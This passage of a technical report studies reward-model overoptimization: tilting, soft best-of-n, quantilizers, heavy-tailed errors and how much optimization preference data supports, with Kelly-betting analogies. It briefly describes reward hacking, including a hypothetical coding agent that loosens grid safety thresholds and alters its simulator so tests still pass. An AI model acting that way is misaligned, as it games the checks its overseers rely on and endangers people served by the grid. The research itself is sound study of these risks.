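This guarantee is highest at q = 0.32, where it is 68 points. The base distribution guarantees only 45 points, and the top 1% guarantees nothing useful, because all the error could be concentrated there. If the limit on average error were 1 point instead of 5, the best choice would be the top 14%, with a guarantee of 86.

In this calculation, optimization has a best strength even without a separate penalty on divergence, because the worst possible error grows as the choice narrows. Assuming the worst error also makes Gillen's method cautious. Independent noise affects good and bad options alike, so in the four-answer example it gave no reason to stop optimizing. Gillen's method protects against errors that fall exactly on the options the system favors, which are a reasonable concern if the system searches hard for high scores.

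Under Gillen's more detailed measure of reliability, the best distribution isn't always a quantilizer, because it sometimes also leaves out the highest estimates if they are too noisy. A constant fraction of full strength can't do this, since under any positive tilt the highest scores gain the most probability.

Gillen lists several weaknesses. Strong optimization requires very high certainty about the goal, which would limit what the system can do and tempt its developers to bypass the restriction. The method gives little protection in situations absent from the training data. A quantilizer might also build a successor that simply maximizes. In the comments, another researcher observed that almost any restraint on an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem, so the important choice is which worst case to guard against.

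A uniform penalty on divergence also slows improvement where the proxy is right. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, starts from the ratio between the tilted probabilities of two outputs. This ratio depends on their base probabilities and the difference between their scores, so tilting moves probability in the wrong direction only if the proxy ranks the worse output higher. The method therefore uses "gated and adaptive regularization" instead of a uniform penalty. Similarly, a bettor might shrink doubtful estimates more than reliable ones.

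### The base policy and the market price

A bettor who lowers c moves towards the market's belief, and a developer who lowers β moves towards the base policy. In both cases, c = 0 means accepting the default. A busy market's price deserves weight because it is often accurate. Traders who think it is wrong can profit by betting against it, which tends to correct it. A base policy has no similar correction when it makes an excellent answer rare, so it deserves weight mainly because its ordinary outputs are known to be tolerable.

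The averages differ too. Fractional Kelly takes an arithmetic average of two beliefs. Reducing a tilt to a fraction c takes a geometric average of two policies, since the new probability of each output is proportional to

(base probability)^(1 − c) × (fully tilted probability)^c.

Suppose a model has only two possible outputs, and full tilting raises the probability of one of them from 1% to 50%. If a developer sends half of all requests to the original model and half to the fully tilted one, that output's overall probability is the arithmetic average, 25.5%. Halving the tilt instead raises its probability to only 9.1%. For small tilts, the two methods give nearly the same probabilities, which is why the best fraction matches the bettor's.

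Geometric averaging is safer when an output is rare under the base policy for good reason, and worse when the proxy gives a high score to a valuable output that the base policy almost never produces. If the base policy never produces an output, its probability stays at zero however strong the tilt.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses this geometric form to combine a base model with one or more reward models. The method scores a small sample of outputs with the gold reward and adjusts the weights to raise the expected result. The weights can be greater than one, and they can be negative, which helps if a reward model tends to prefer worse answers.

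For questions with two possible answers, they derive the best weights when each model's support for the correct answer is normally distributed across questions. The weights are proportional to the inverse of the support's covariance matrix multiplied by the models' average support. Rising and Wyner's Kelly portfolio has the same form, with average excess returns in place of average support. Both formulas give less weight to models with correlated errors or assets with correlated returns. If a single model picks the right answer 84% of the time, ten such models combined would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 91% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

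The formula sets the weights' relative sizes but not their overall scale. If the system samples its answer from the combined distribution, accuracy keeps improving as all the weights grow together. Wang and colleagues therefore allow an optional penalty on large weights, which again creates a tradeoff between accuracy and the size of the weights.

### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n has one setting, the number of samples n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a second, β. The model still draws n outputs, but then picks one with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 this is the base policy, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

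Picking one of n samples can make an output at most n times as likely as before, however high it scores, so n limits how much the method can favor rare outputs. The tilt β sets how much weight the method gives to score differences. When β is small, the method acts like a tilt of β(n − 1)/n, so with four samples a developer would have to set β a third higher than the best tilt to achieve it.

As the number of samples n grows, the method approaches ideal tilting, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. With 16 samples, this bound is 0.09 nats at β = 2 but 344 nats at β = 10, which is too large to be useful. Strong tilts may therefore need far more samples.

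In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe choosing a moderate β as hedging against scores that are too high. They find the best setting from examples with both proxy and true scores. Because two settings can be hard to choose together, they also propose drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, so that only its average needs tuning. When scores are uniformly distributed, this method's divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of ideal tilting at the same average score.

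Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, argue for an intermediate β at a given n when the reward model is imperfect. A larger β allows a greater improvement but increases the damage from errors in the scores. Their argument balances upper limits on these two effects, so it doesn't determine the best β. In their experiment with a small language model, ordinary best-of-n with a weak reward model got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline.

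Robot control provides a more detailed test. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot policy propose 75 movements at a time in a simulator. A second simulator, with deliberate errors, scored the proposals for safety and progress. They ran 600 episodes for each setting and counted how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule. Without selection, it did so in 43.8% of episodes.

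| Error in the scoring simulator | Highest score always wins | Soft selection | β used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 2 |

They divide the scores by their typical spread before applying β, so these β values aren't comparable with those in the earlier examples. At β = 0.5, most of the benefit under the two arm errors disappeared.

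The pattern fits the shrinkage result. With noisy object positions, always taking the highest score barely improved on no selection, so the scores contained little useful information. This was also the case where the softest of the three selections worked. But each percentage has a margin of error of about ±3 points, and Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β for each kind of error. Picking the best value afterwards favours lucky settings, so the true benefit of soft selection is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

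## When optimizing harder makes things worse, and when it only disappoints

Optimizing an imperfect proxy hard isn't always harmful. In the four-answer example, half of the variation in scores was noise, yet true value kept rising as the tilt increased. In the example with the rare hack, true value eventually fell below its starting point. The favoured outputs were worth less than their scores in both examples, but the developer would have gained by stopping earlier only in the second.

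### The optimizer's curse

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. The forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The choice does no harm, because the other two options are also worth zero.

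The same calculation works when the options differ. Suppose that n options have normally distributed true values with mean zero and variance s², and that their scores contain independent normal errors with variance τ². The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²). If M is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the best score averages M√(s² + τ²). The option behind it is worth s²/(s² + τ²) times its score on average, which gives

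true value of the chosen option = M × s²/√(s² + τ²),

disappointment = M × τ²/√(s² + τ²).

The table uses true values with a standard deviation of 10 points and errors with a standard deviation of 20.

| Number of options | Best score | True value of the chosen option | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.4 | 6.9 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 56.1 | 11.2 | 44.9 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 14.5 | 58.0 |
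| 10,000 | 86.1 | 17.2 | 68.9 |

When errors are twice as large as the true differences, even half Kelly loses a bettor money. For a developer choosing among outputs with errors this large, the disappointment is four times the true value, but considering more options still leads to a better choice. Considering fewer options reduces the disappointment only by leaving the developer with a worse output. Multiplying the forecast by s²/(s² + τ²), which is 0.2 here, instead removes the disappointment without changing the choice.

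The bettor is worse off because the stake depends on the size of the estimate, whereas picking the best option depends only on the ranking. Disappointment turns into a loss when another decision depends on the size of the score. For example, if going from 100 options to 1,000 uses computing time worth 10 points, a developer who trusts the scores expects a net gain of 6.4 points but loses 6.7.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct the results of randomized experiments, separates these two problems. One is overrating the winner, and the other is regret, the loss from failing to pick the best treatment. Finding the best treatment eliminates regret, but a company also needs an accurate estimate of the effect to decide whether the treatment is worth deploying. The best correction depends on which problem the company wants to solve.

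Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaced some of the simulated figures but kept the qualitative finding that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. If one option is far better than the rest, it wins whatever the error in its estimate, so its winning is only weak evidence that the error was in its favor.

### When bad options have noisier scores

Picking the option with the highest estimate can be worse than picking at random if the errors are larger for worse options. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 dollars each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2 dollars. The other five are worth −20 dollars each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100 dollars. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, so picking it yields −17 dollars on average,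 compared with −5 dollars for picking at random.

Under tilting, this kind of error produces a curve with the same shape as the bettor's, and it does so without any penalty on divergence. The calculation is original. Suppose that half of a model's outputs are familiar and worth 60 points, and half are unfamiliar and worth 40. Both kinds have normally distributed errors that average zero, with variance σ₁² for familiar outputs and σ₂² for unfamiliar ones. Tilting by β multiplies the share of a group worth v by a factor proportional to exp(βv + ½β²σ²), where σ² is that group's error variance. The logarithm of the odds of getting a familiar output therefore changes by

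20β − ½β²(σ₂² − σ₁²).

The first term is the gain from a real difference in quality. The second comes from lucky errors, which are larger among the unfamiliar outputs. If the errors have standard deviations of 5 and 15 points, the best tilt is β = 0.1, which raises average true value from 50 to 54.6. The average returns to 50 at β = 0.2 and falls to 40.9 at β = 0.3. As with the Kelly stake, half the best tilt gives three quarters of the improvement in the log odds, and twice the best tilt gives none.

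Optimizing at a fraction of full strength can help here, although shrinking the noisier scores would be better. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy does this, but Arbital points out that it assumes a correct prior and correct estimates of the error variances. If any of these are badly wrong somewhere, a wide enough search will tend to find the mistake.

A proxy's overall accuracy gives little protection against such mistakes. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) shows that if every score is within ε of the true value, the option with the best score is at most 2ε worse than the best option. In the worst case, the chosen option is overrated by ε and the best one is underrated by ε. But the error must be within ε for every option. If the average error across 1,000 options is 5 points, one of them could still be overrated by 5,000.

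### Light and heavy tails

Strong optimization can also fail when errors are independent of true value, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Otherwise its tail is light, as with the normal distribution.

Suppose an output scores 60 points above average, and true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The score is about 8,000 times more likely to come from 30 points of true value and 30 points of error than from 60 points of error alone. High scores therefore come with high true values. If instead the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error.

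*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs grows without limit as the score cutoff rises. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, this average eventually returns to its level before selection. In the 1/x³ example, outputs scoring above 100 are about 3 points better than average, and those scoring above 1,000 are only about 0.3 points better.

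"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because an independent error never makes selection favour worse outputs, so true value cannot fall below its starting average. A developer who optimizes too hard still loses the earlier gains and the resources used to optimize. Stopping at a moderate threshold would have avoided the decline.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance that a base policy's score exceeds t is 1/t³. A new policy could produce outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behave like the base policy. This would raise the average score by 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing outputs above 1,000,000 one time in 100,000 would raise the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. In both cases true value might hardly change, since at least 99% of outputs are as before. Kwa and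 colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed score, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average with an arbitrarily small divergence.

Tilting at a fraction of full strength doesn't help either when the scores have a heavy upper tail, because the weights add up to infinity for every positive β and so don't define a policy. Real models have finitely many possible outputs, so their weights have a finite sum. But if the scores behave like a heavy tail over a wide enough range, even a weak tilt can put most of the probability on outputs with extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed score would prevent this, so developers could limit the scores directly.

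Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the other scored a similar set as well as 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, but these were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02. These results are modest evidence for light-tailed errors in those two models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence, which their positive results depend on, seems not to hold in practice.

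### Errors related to true value

Under the name "benign Goodhart", Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe the case where a proxy becomes less informative at high scores but the goal keeps improving. It occurs when true value and error are both normal and true value has the larger variance. If k is the covariance between them, the average true value of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

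m × (s² + k)/(s² + τ² + 2k).

When the errors are independent, k is zero and the multiplier is again s²/(s² + τ²), the best fraction of Kelly. The multiplier is the amount of true value that comes with each point of score, and it is not a reason to stop optimizing.

The correlation between score and true value nevertheless falls towards zero among the selected outputs. If both standard deviations are 10, the correlation is 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.23 among those scoring at least 50. Those outputs are still worth about 27 points more than average. The correlation falls because their scores are close together, so the differences between them are mostly noise. A developer therefore can't conclude that optimization has become harmful just because the correlation is weaker among the highest-scoring outputs.

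Majka and El-Mhamdi also summarize an earlier theorem by El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang on independent errors. When true value has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, optimization becomes useless, and the problem is more severe the heavier the error's tail is. When both tails are heavy, the outcome depends on which is heavier. This agrees with the result of Kwa and colleagues.

If errors aren't independent of true value, lighter tails can make the results of optimization worse instead of better. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, true value averages 1 and can't fall below zero, and the least valuable outputs tend to have the largest errors. Selecting high scores then drives true value towards zero, the worst possible result. Outputs scoring above 100 have an average true value of about 0.01 with one error tail and about 0.0001 with a lighter one. At such high scores, the lighter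 tail gives worse results because an error of a given size is a stronger sign of a bad output. Checking that errors have light tails is therefore not enough if the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors.

### Running into a constraint

True value can also fall without any noise, because improving the proxy eventually requires giving up something else. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so every policy is a point in a solid with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a direction.

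A walker who wants to go east but has a compass set to north-east faces the same problem. On open ground, walking 100 metres north-east takes them 71 metres east. Suppose they then reach a fence running 22.5 degrees west of north. Every 100 metres they walk northwards along the fence still makes 38 metres of progress to the north-east, but also takes them 38 metres west. After about 185 metres along the fence, they have lost all their progress east.

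In this example the best place to stop is the fence, 71 metres east of the start. The angle between proxy and goal is 45 degrees, a correlation of 0.71, so the earlier shrinkage formula gives half strength. But if the full route runs 100 metres to the fence and then 300 metres along it, stopping halfway leaves you only 32 metres east. The right fraction depends on where the constraint lies, which we can't infer from the correlation.

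Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate on open ground. For the walker, the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71, and the rate along the fence is 0.38, so the walker should stop. If the fence ran due north, the rate would equal the threshold, and the walker would move neither east nor west by following it.

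In simulated grids, trees and random environments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule protects against the worst true reward within an angle θ of the proxy, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. If θ is set too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

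In a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the world has several valuable features and limited resources, and the proxy measures only some of the features. Maximizing the proxy pushes every unmeasured feature to its minimum, because any resources spent on it could raise a measured one instead. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts this result but argues that it doesn't by itself show that the world gets worse.

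In Neth's example, whether maximizing a proxy raises or lowers true value depends on the starting point. There are two features, happiness x and beauty y, with true value x + y and the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy is happiness alone, and maximizing it leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If both features start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, compactness, under which optimization eventually becomes harmful. Neth objects that compactness guarantees harm only if unmeasured features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any true objective with a lower limit, although proxies can fail for those too. He proposes Actual Balance, which holds if at least one unmeasured feature matters so much that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing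 the proxy then leaves things worse than they were at the start.

Actual Balance is easier to judge than the tails of an error distribution, because we only need to know whether people would accept losing some unmeasured thing entirely. But we can't use it to predict when the decline begins. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, there is some slack, so happiness can rise to 3.58 without reducing beauty. Stopping halfway to maximum happiness leaves total value at 6.56, close to the maximum of 6.64. With no slack at the start, the same halfway point could be worse than doing nothing.

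Neth's practical suggestion, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy, stop once things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse. But the damage may appear late or have a cause other than the optimization, and an AI system would also have to let people switch it off.

### How much a safe proxy must specify

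A more detailed proxy would leave fewer things unmeasured, but a proxy for a very capable agent may need an enormous amount of detail. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. The outcomes fall into many groups, and circumstances make only one group attainable. The agent learns which group that is and brings about the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which group is attainable, so its top-ranked outcome must be safe in most groups.

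If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half of the time, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 bits of information about the designer's preferences for each group. For a million groups, that is 2.3 million bits. Their general theorem has the form

bits ≥ (1/a) × KL(required safety ‖ safety under an unrelated proxy),

where a is the highest chance, averaged over possible circumstances, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The divergence compares two biased coins, whose chances of heads are the two levels of safety. For a coding agent, one outcome is an entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues think such a record could take terabytes to specify, and that a proxy might need to cover millions or billions of them.

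That estimate makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome tells the designer nothing about any other. A second theorem allows outcomes within a cluster to share a value, but the clusters are still independent. Human preferences have much more structure. For example, a rule against outcomes in which many people die covers an immense number of cases, though it is difficult to state precisely enough for a capable optimizer. The theorem shows how the number of bits needed grows when preferences don't generalize, but it is weak evidence about how many a real system would need.

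Their explanation of why limited capability helps is more broadly convincing. Doing serious damage usually takes skill, so an untrained robot that moves at random only falls over. In another example, a coding agent runs an energy grid, and its proxy rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. A very capable agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator so the code still passes. A less capable agent might not find that plan, and could then reduce outages only by fixing faults.

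Goldilocks' Law, a theorem about weak optimization, doesn't specify how weak the optimization must be, so optimizing at half of an agent's full strength could still be far too much.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this uncertainty calls for a general limit on optimization. They argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly, and that no formal objective fully captures what developers want. Because developers can't write down the true goal, they can't work out the tails of the error distribution or predict when optimization will become harmful. For general-purpose AI, Maier et al. consider active harm a plausible default outcome of continued optimization, and recommend stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

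The argument supports caution better than it supports that default. An unknown error could be the harmful kind, but it isn't necessarily, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails. Developers can also rate outputs during training and notice some declines as they begin. But they can't rate outputs they haven't seen, which is a stronger reason for caution. A safety margin is hard to size for the same reason, since developers can't calculate half of a limit they don't know.

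### A rare harmful output and a hard cap

The problem may not show up in ratings, as a small example shows. Suppose a base policy gives answers worth 40 points and answers worth 60 points almost equally often, and the proxy scores both correctly. One time in 10,000, the policy gives a harmful answer that is worth 0 points, but the proxy scores it at 100. The developer sets a penalty of 5 points per nat, so full strength is β = 0.2.

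| Fraction of full strength (c) | Share of harmful answers | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.11% | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.95% | 58.0 | 57.1 |
| 0.75 | 7.1% | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 37% | 74.5 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 | 97% | 98.8 | 1.8 |

A sample of 1,000 rated outputs has a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer. If it contains none, the proxy looks perfect and the small-tilt formula gives full strength. Even with unlimited ratings, the formula gives c = 0.995, because the harmful answer is too rare to affect the covariance much. Half strength works well here, but only by luck. If the harmful answer scored 140 instead of 100, half strength would lower average true value to 37.8.

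Tilting is dangerous in this example because it can multiply an output's probability by a very large factor. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizing, puts a hard cap on that factor. The top-scoring outputs it keeps had a total probability of q, and rescaling them to sum to one makes each at most 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, this gives

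expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost under the base policy)/q.

The bound holds whatever the proxy's errors look like, including when they have heavy tails or are largest for the worst outputs.

With q = 1/2, the quantilizer gives harmful answers 0.02% of the time and averages a true value of 59.99, higher than tilting achieves at any strength. Its divergence from the base policy is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.36 for half-strength tilting, but it gives the harmful answer almost 50 times less often. Divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can stay small while one rare output becomes much more common. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, and best-of-10 averages 59.9 points in this example.

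A quantilizer can still optimize too hard. At q = 1/10,000 it gives only harmful answers. The cap also limits the benefits. If the base policy produces an excellent output one time in a million, the quantilizer can produce it at most 1/q times as often.

To choose q, a developer needs an upper limit on the base policy's expected cost, which is hard to establish when the cost comes from rare outputs. If 1,000 rated outputs include no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident only that the base policy's harmful share is below about 0.3%. If that limit holds, the harmful share after optimization must be below 0.6% at q = 1/2, but could be almost 30% at q = 1/100.

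## How much optimization a reward model can support

Whether optimization eventually does harm depends on errors that developers can't list in advance, so the safest way to find the right strength is to measure it. Developers can optimize against a reward model at many strengths, score the results with a more reliable measure, and see where the true objective peaks. These experiments also show how the peak changes when the reward model is trained on more data.

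### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments in 2022. Collecting human ratings at every optimization strength would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs.

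They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small tilts, d is proportional to β, so it is the natural counterpart of a stake. For best-of-n, the gold reward fitted the formula

gain = d(a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. This is the same parabola as the bettor's approximate growth rate. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and optimizing at c times that value achieves c(2 − c) of the maximum. If the peak were at 8 nats, for example, reaching it would take best-of-8,100, but best-of-19 would reach 2 nats and already achieve three quarters of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

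For reinforcement learning, the best fit for the gain was d(a − b ln d). Under this formula, c times the best d gives c(1 − ln c) of the maximum gain. Half the best d therefore gives 85% of the maximum and twice the best d gives 61%, whereas a bettor at double Kelly has no growth.

The parabola matches the bettor's but has a different cause. Independent normal errors can reduce *a*, but they never make true value fall, so they can't produce the term *b*. A developer therefore can't calculate the peak from the amount of noise alone.

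Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but a and b didn't change regularly enough to give a formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a larger language model as the base policy hardly changed the divergence at which the gold reward peaked. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

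### A ceiling set by preference data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the missing formula. In their model, the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The developer has M preference comparisons and may move at most K nats from the base policy. However the developer uses the data, the average gain in true reward is at most

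σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit set by K would apply even if the developer knew every reward exactly. Raising the average of a normal distribution by Δ takes a divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). This is why the gold reward at first rises with the square root of the divergence.

The second limit, set by M, comes from counting answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one is no better on average than using the base policy. At best, the developer can pick the highest-reward answer among the 2pM. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and setting N = 2pM gives the limit.

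Increasing the divergence K beyond ln(1 + 2pM) brings no further benefit, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log M. Their formula levels off at that point instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the data. Their proof that a developer can come close to this limit uses a posterior mean as the proxy. Optimizing a correct posterior mean does no harm at any strength, but optimizing an ordinary reward model too strongly can.

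The formula is more useful for deciding how fast K should grow than for choosing its value, partly because nobody knows p for a real reward model. In the proof, the developer compares every pair within a set of √(2M) answers, which guarantees a gain only up to a divergence of about ln(p√(2M)). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the useful limit on K could be from 6.7 to 13.3 nats. With p = 0.01, the range is 2.0 to 8.7 nats.

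A different argument leads to the same rule without assuming that answers are independent. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model by its average squared error ε² under the base policy. It proves that in the worst case, any method falls short of a target policy by at least ¼√(C × ε²). Here C is the average factor by which the target policy raises the probability of its own outputs. If the target policy keeps only the best fraction q of outputs, C is 1/q and the divergence K is ln(1/q), so C = e^K.

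The next step is original to this report. Suppose that ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, as the squared error of an average does. The worst-case loss then depends on e^K/M, so it stays the same if K grows by ln 500 whenever M grows 500-fold. Under this argument too, the divergence a reward model can support grows like log M.

### What 500 times more data buys

To test their formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached for any n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats.

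With noiseless labels and the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gain therefore clearly grows slowly with M, but the experiment barely distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M. Statistical tests favoured √(ln M) over ln M for the two larger proxies and found no difference for the smallest. Tilting gave almost the same results as best-of-n.

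Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The line in √(ln M) then explained 95% to 96% of the variation, though the line in ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues suggest that the noise averages out only with more comparisons. All of these fits concern the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly.

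If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by 40%. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would add 22%. Doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion. Early data help more if few comparisons are relevant to each prompt. With p = 0.01, the theoretical limit rises by 84% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

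The same 500-fold increase supports ln 500 ≈ 6.2 more nats of divergence, which for best-of-n means drawing 500 times as many samples per prompt. Under the more cautious formula with √(2M), it supports 3.1 more nats, or about 22 times as many samples. Either way, the developer can optimize much harder but gains only modestly from doing so.

### Two information ceilings

Information also limits how fast Kelly's gambler can grow his capital. His maximum growth rate equals the information he receives over the private wire, so four times the information allows four times the growth, whereas four times the divergence at most doubles the gain in reward.

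Most of this difference arises because the formulas measure different things. The wire that is right 60% of the time carries 0.0201 nats, and √(2 × 0.0201) is 0.2, the gambler's edge. So the expected profit on a fixed stake follows the square-root formula too, with σ = 1. Growth is proportional to the information because the gambler also stakes in proportion to the edge and volatility cancels half of the gain.

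Adding a penalty on divergence makes the two cases match. With a perfect proxy and a penalty of λ per nat, the developer maximizes σ√(2K) − λK. The best divergence is K = σ²/(2λ²), which gives a net gain of λK. This gain is proportional to the number of nats, like the gambler's growth.

The ceilings still respond differently to more data. A gambler who gets equally reliable reports on twice as many games can bet on all of them and double the total growth. A developer returns one answer per prompt, and identifying the best of N candidates takes only ln N nats, however many comparisons there are. A gambler who instead uses the extra data to estimate one kind of edge better also reaches a limit. If errors start as large as the true edges, 500 times as much data raises the best fraction of Kelly from 0.5 to 0.998 and nearly doubles growth, and more data then adds almost nothing.

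### Choosing the strength on a held-out sample

Developers can find the peak directly, without a formula for it. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and calculates the n or β at which the expected true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this happens when the covariance between true reward and proxy rank among the selected outputs reaches zero. The general formula for the best tilt gives the same stopping point when divergence isn't penalized.

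HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, but there are counterexamples. Suppose that, ranked by proxy score, the bottom half of outputs have a true reward of 0, the next 49% have 1, the next 0.99% have 0 and the top 0.01% have 1. Best-of-n then averages 0.92 at n = 5, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so expected true reward rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if true reward, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. Otherwise, it is safer to try a range of settings than to solve for a single peak.

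A small increase in n moves probability towards outputs above the e^(−1/n) quantile, which is the 94th percentile at n = 16 and the 99.9th at n = 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 rated outputs contains only about one above the 99.9th percentile. Developers who plan to optimize hard should therefore use most of their trusted ratings on high-scoring outputs, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

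In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that was wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to a single prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned β gave an expected true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained proxies on preference data with a quarter of the labels wrong. When a proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best β was zero, which means using the base policy.

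Aminian and colleagues argue for an intermediate β. They derive an upper limit on regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. This limit depends on a measure of the proxy's error that weights the largest errors more heavily as β grows.

Suppose the proxy is exact for 99% of outputs and wrong by 0.5 for the rest. The error measure, expressed as a typical error, is 0.05 when β is close to zero. It doubles to 0.10 at β = 10, reaches 0.37 at β = 40, and approaches 0.5 for ordinary best-of-n. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to its quality only if developers optimize gently.

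### Training, selection and prompts

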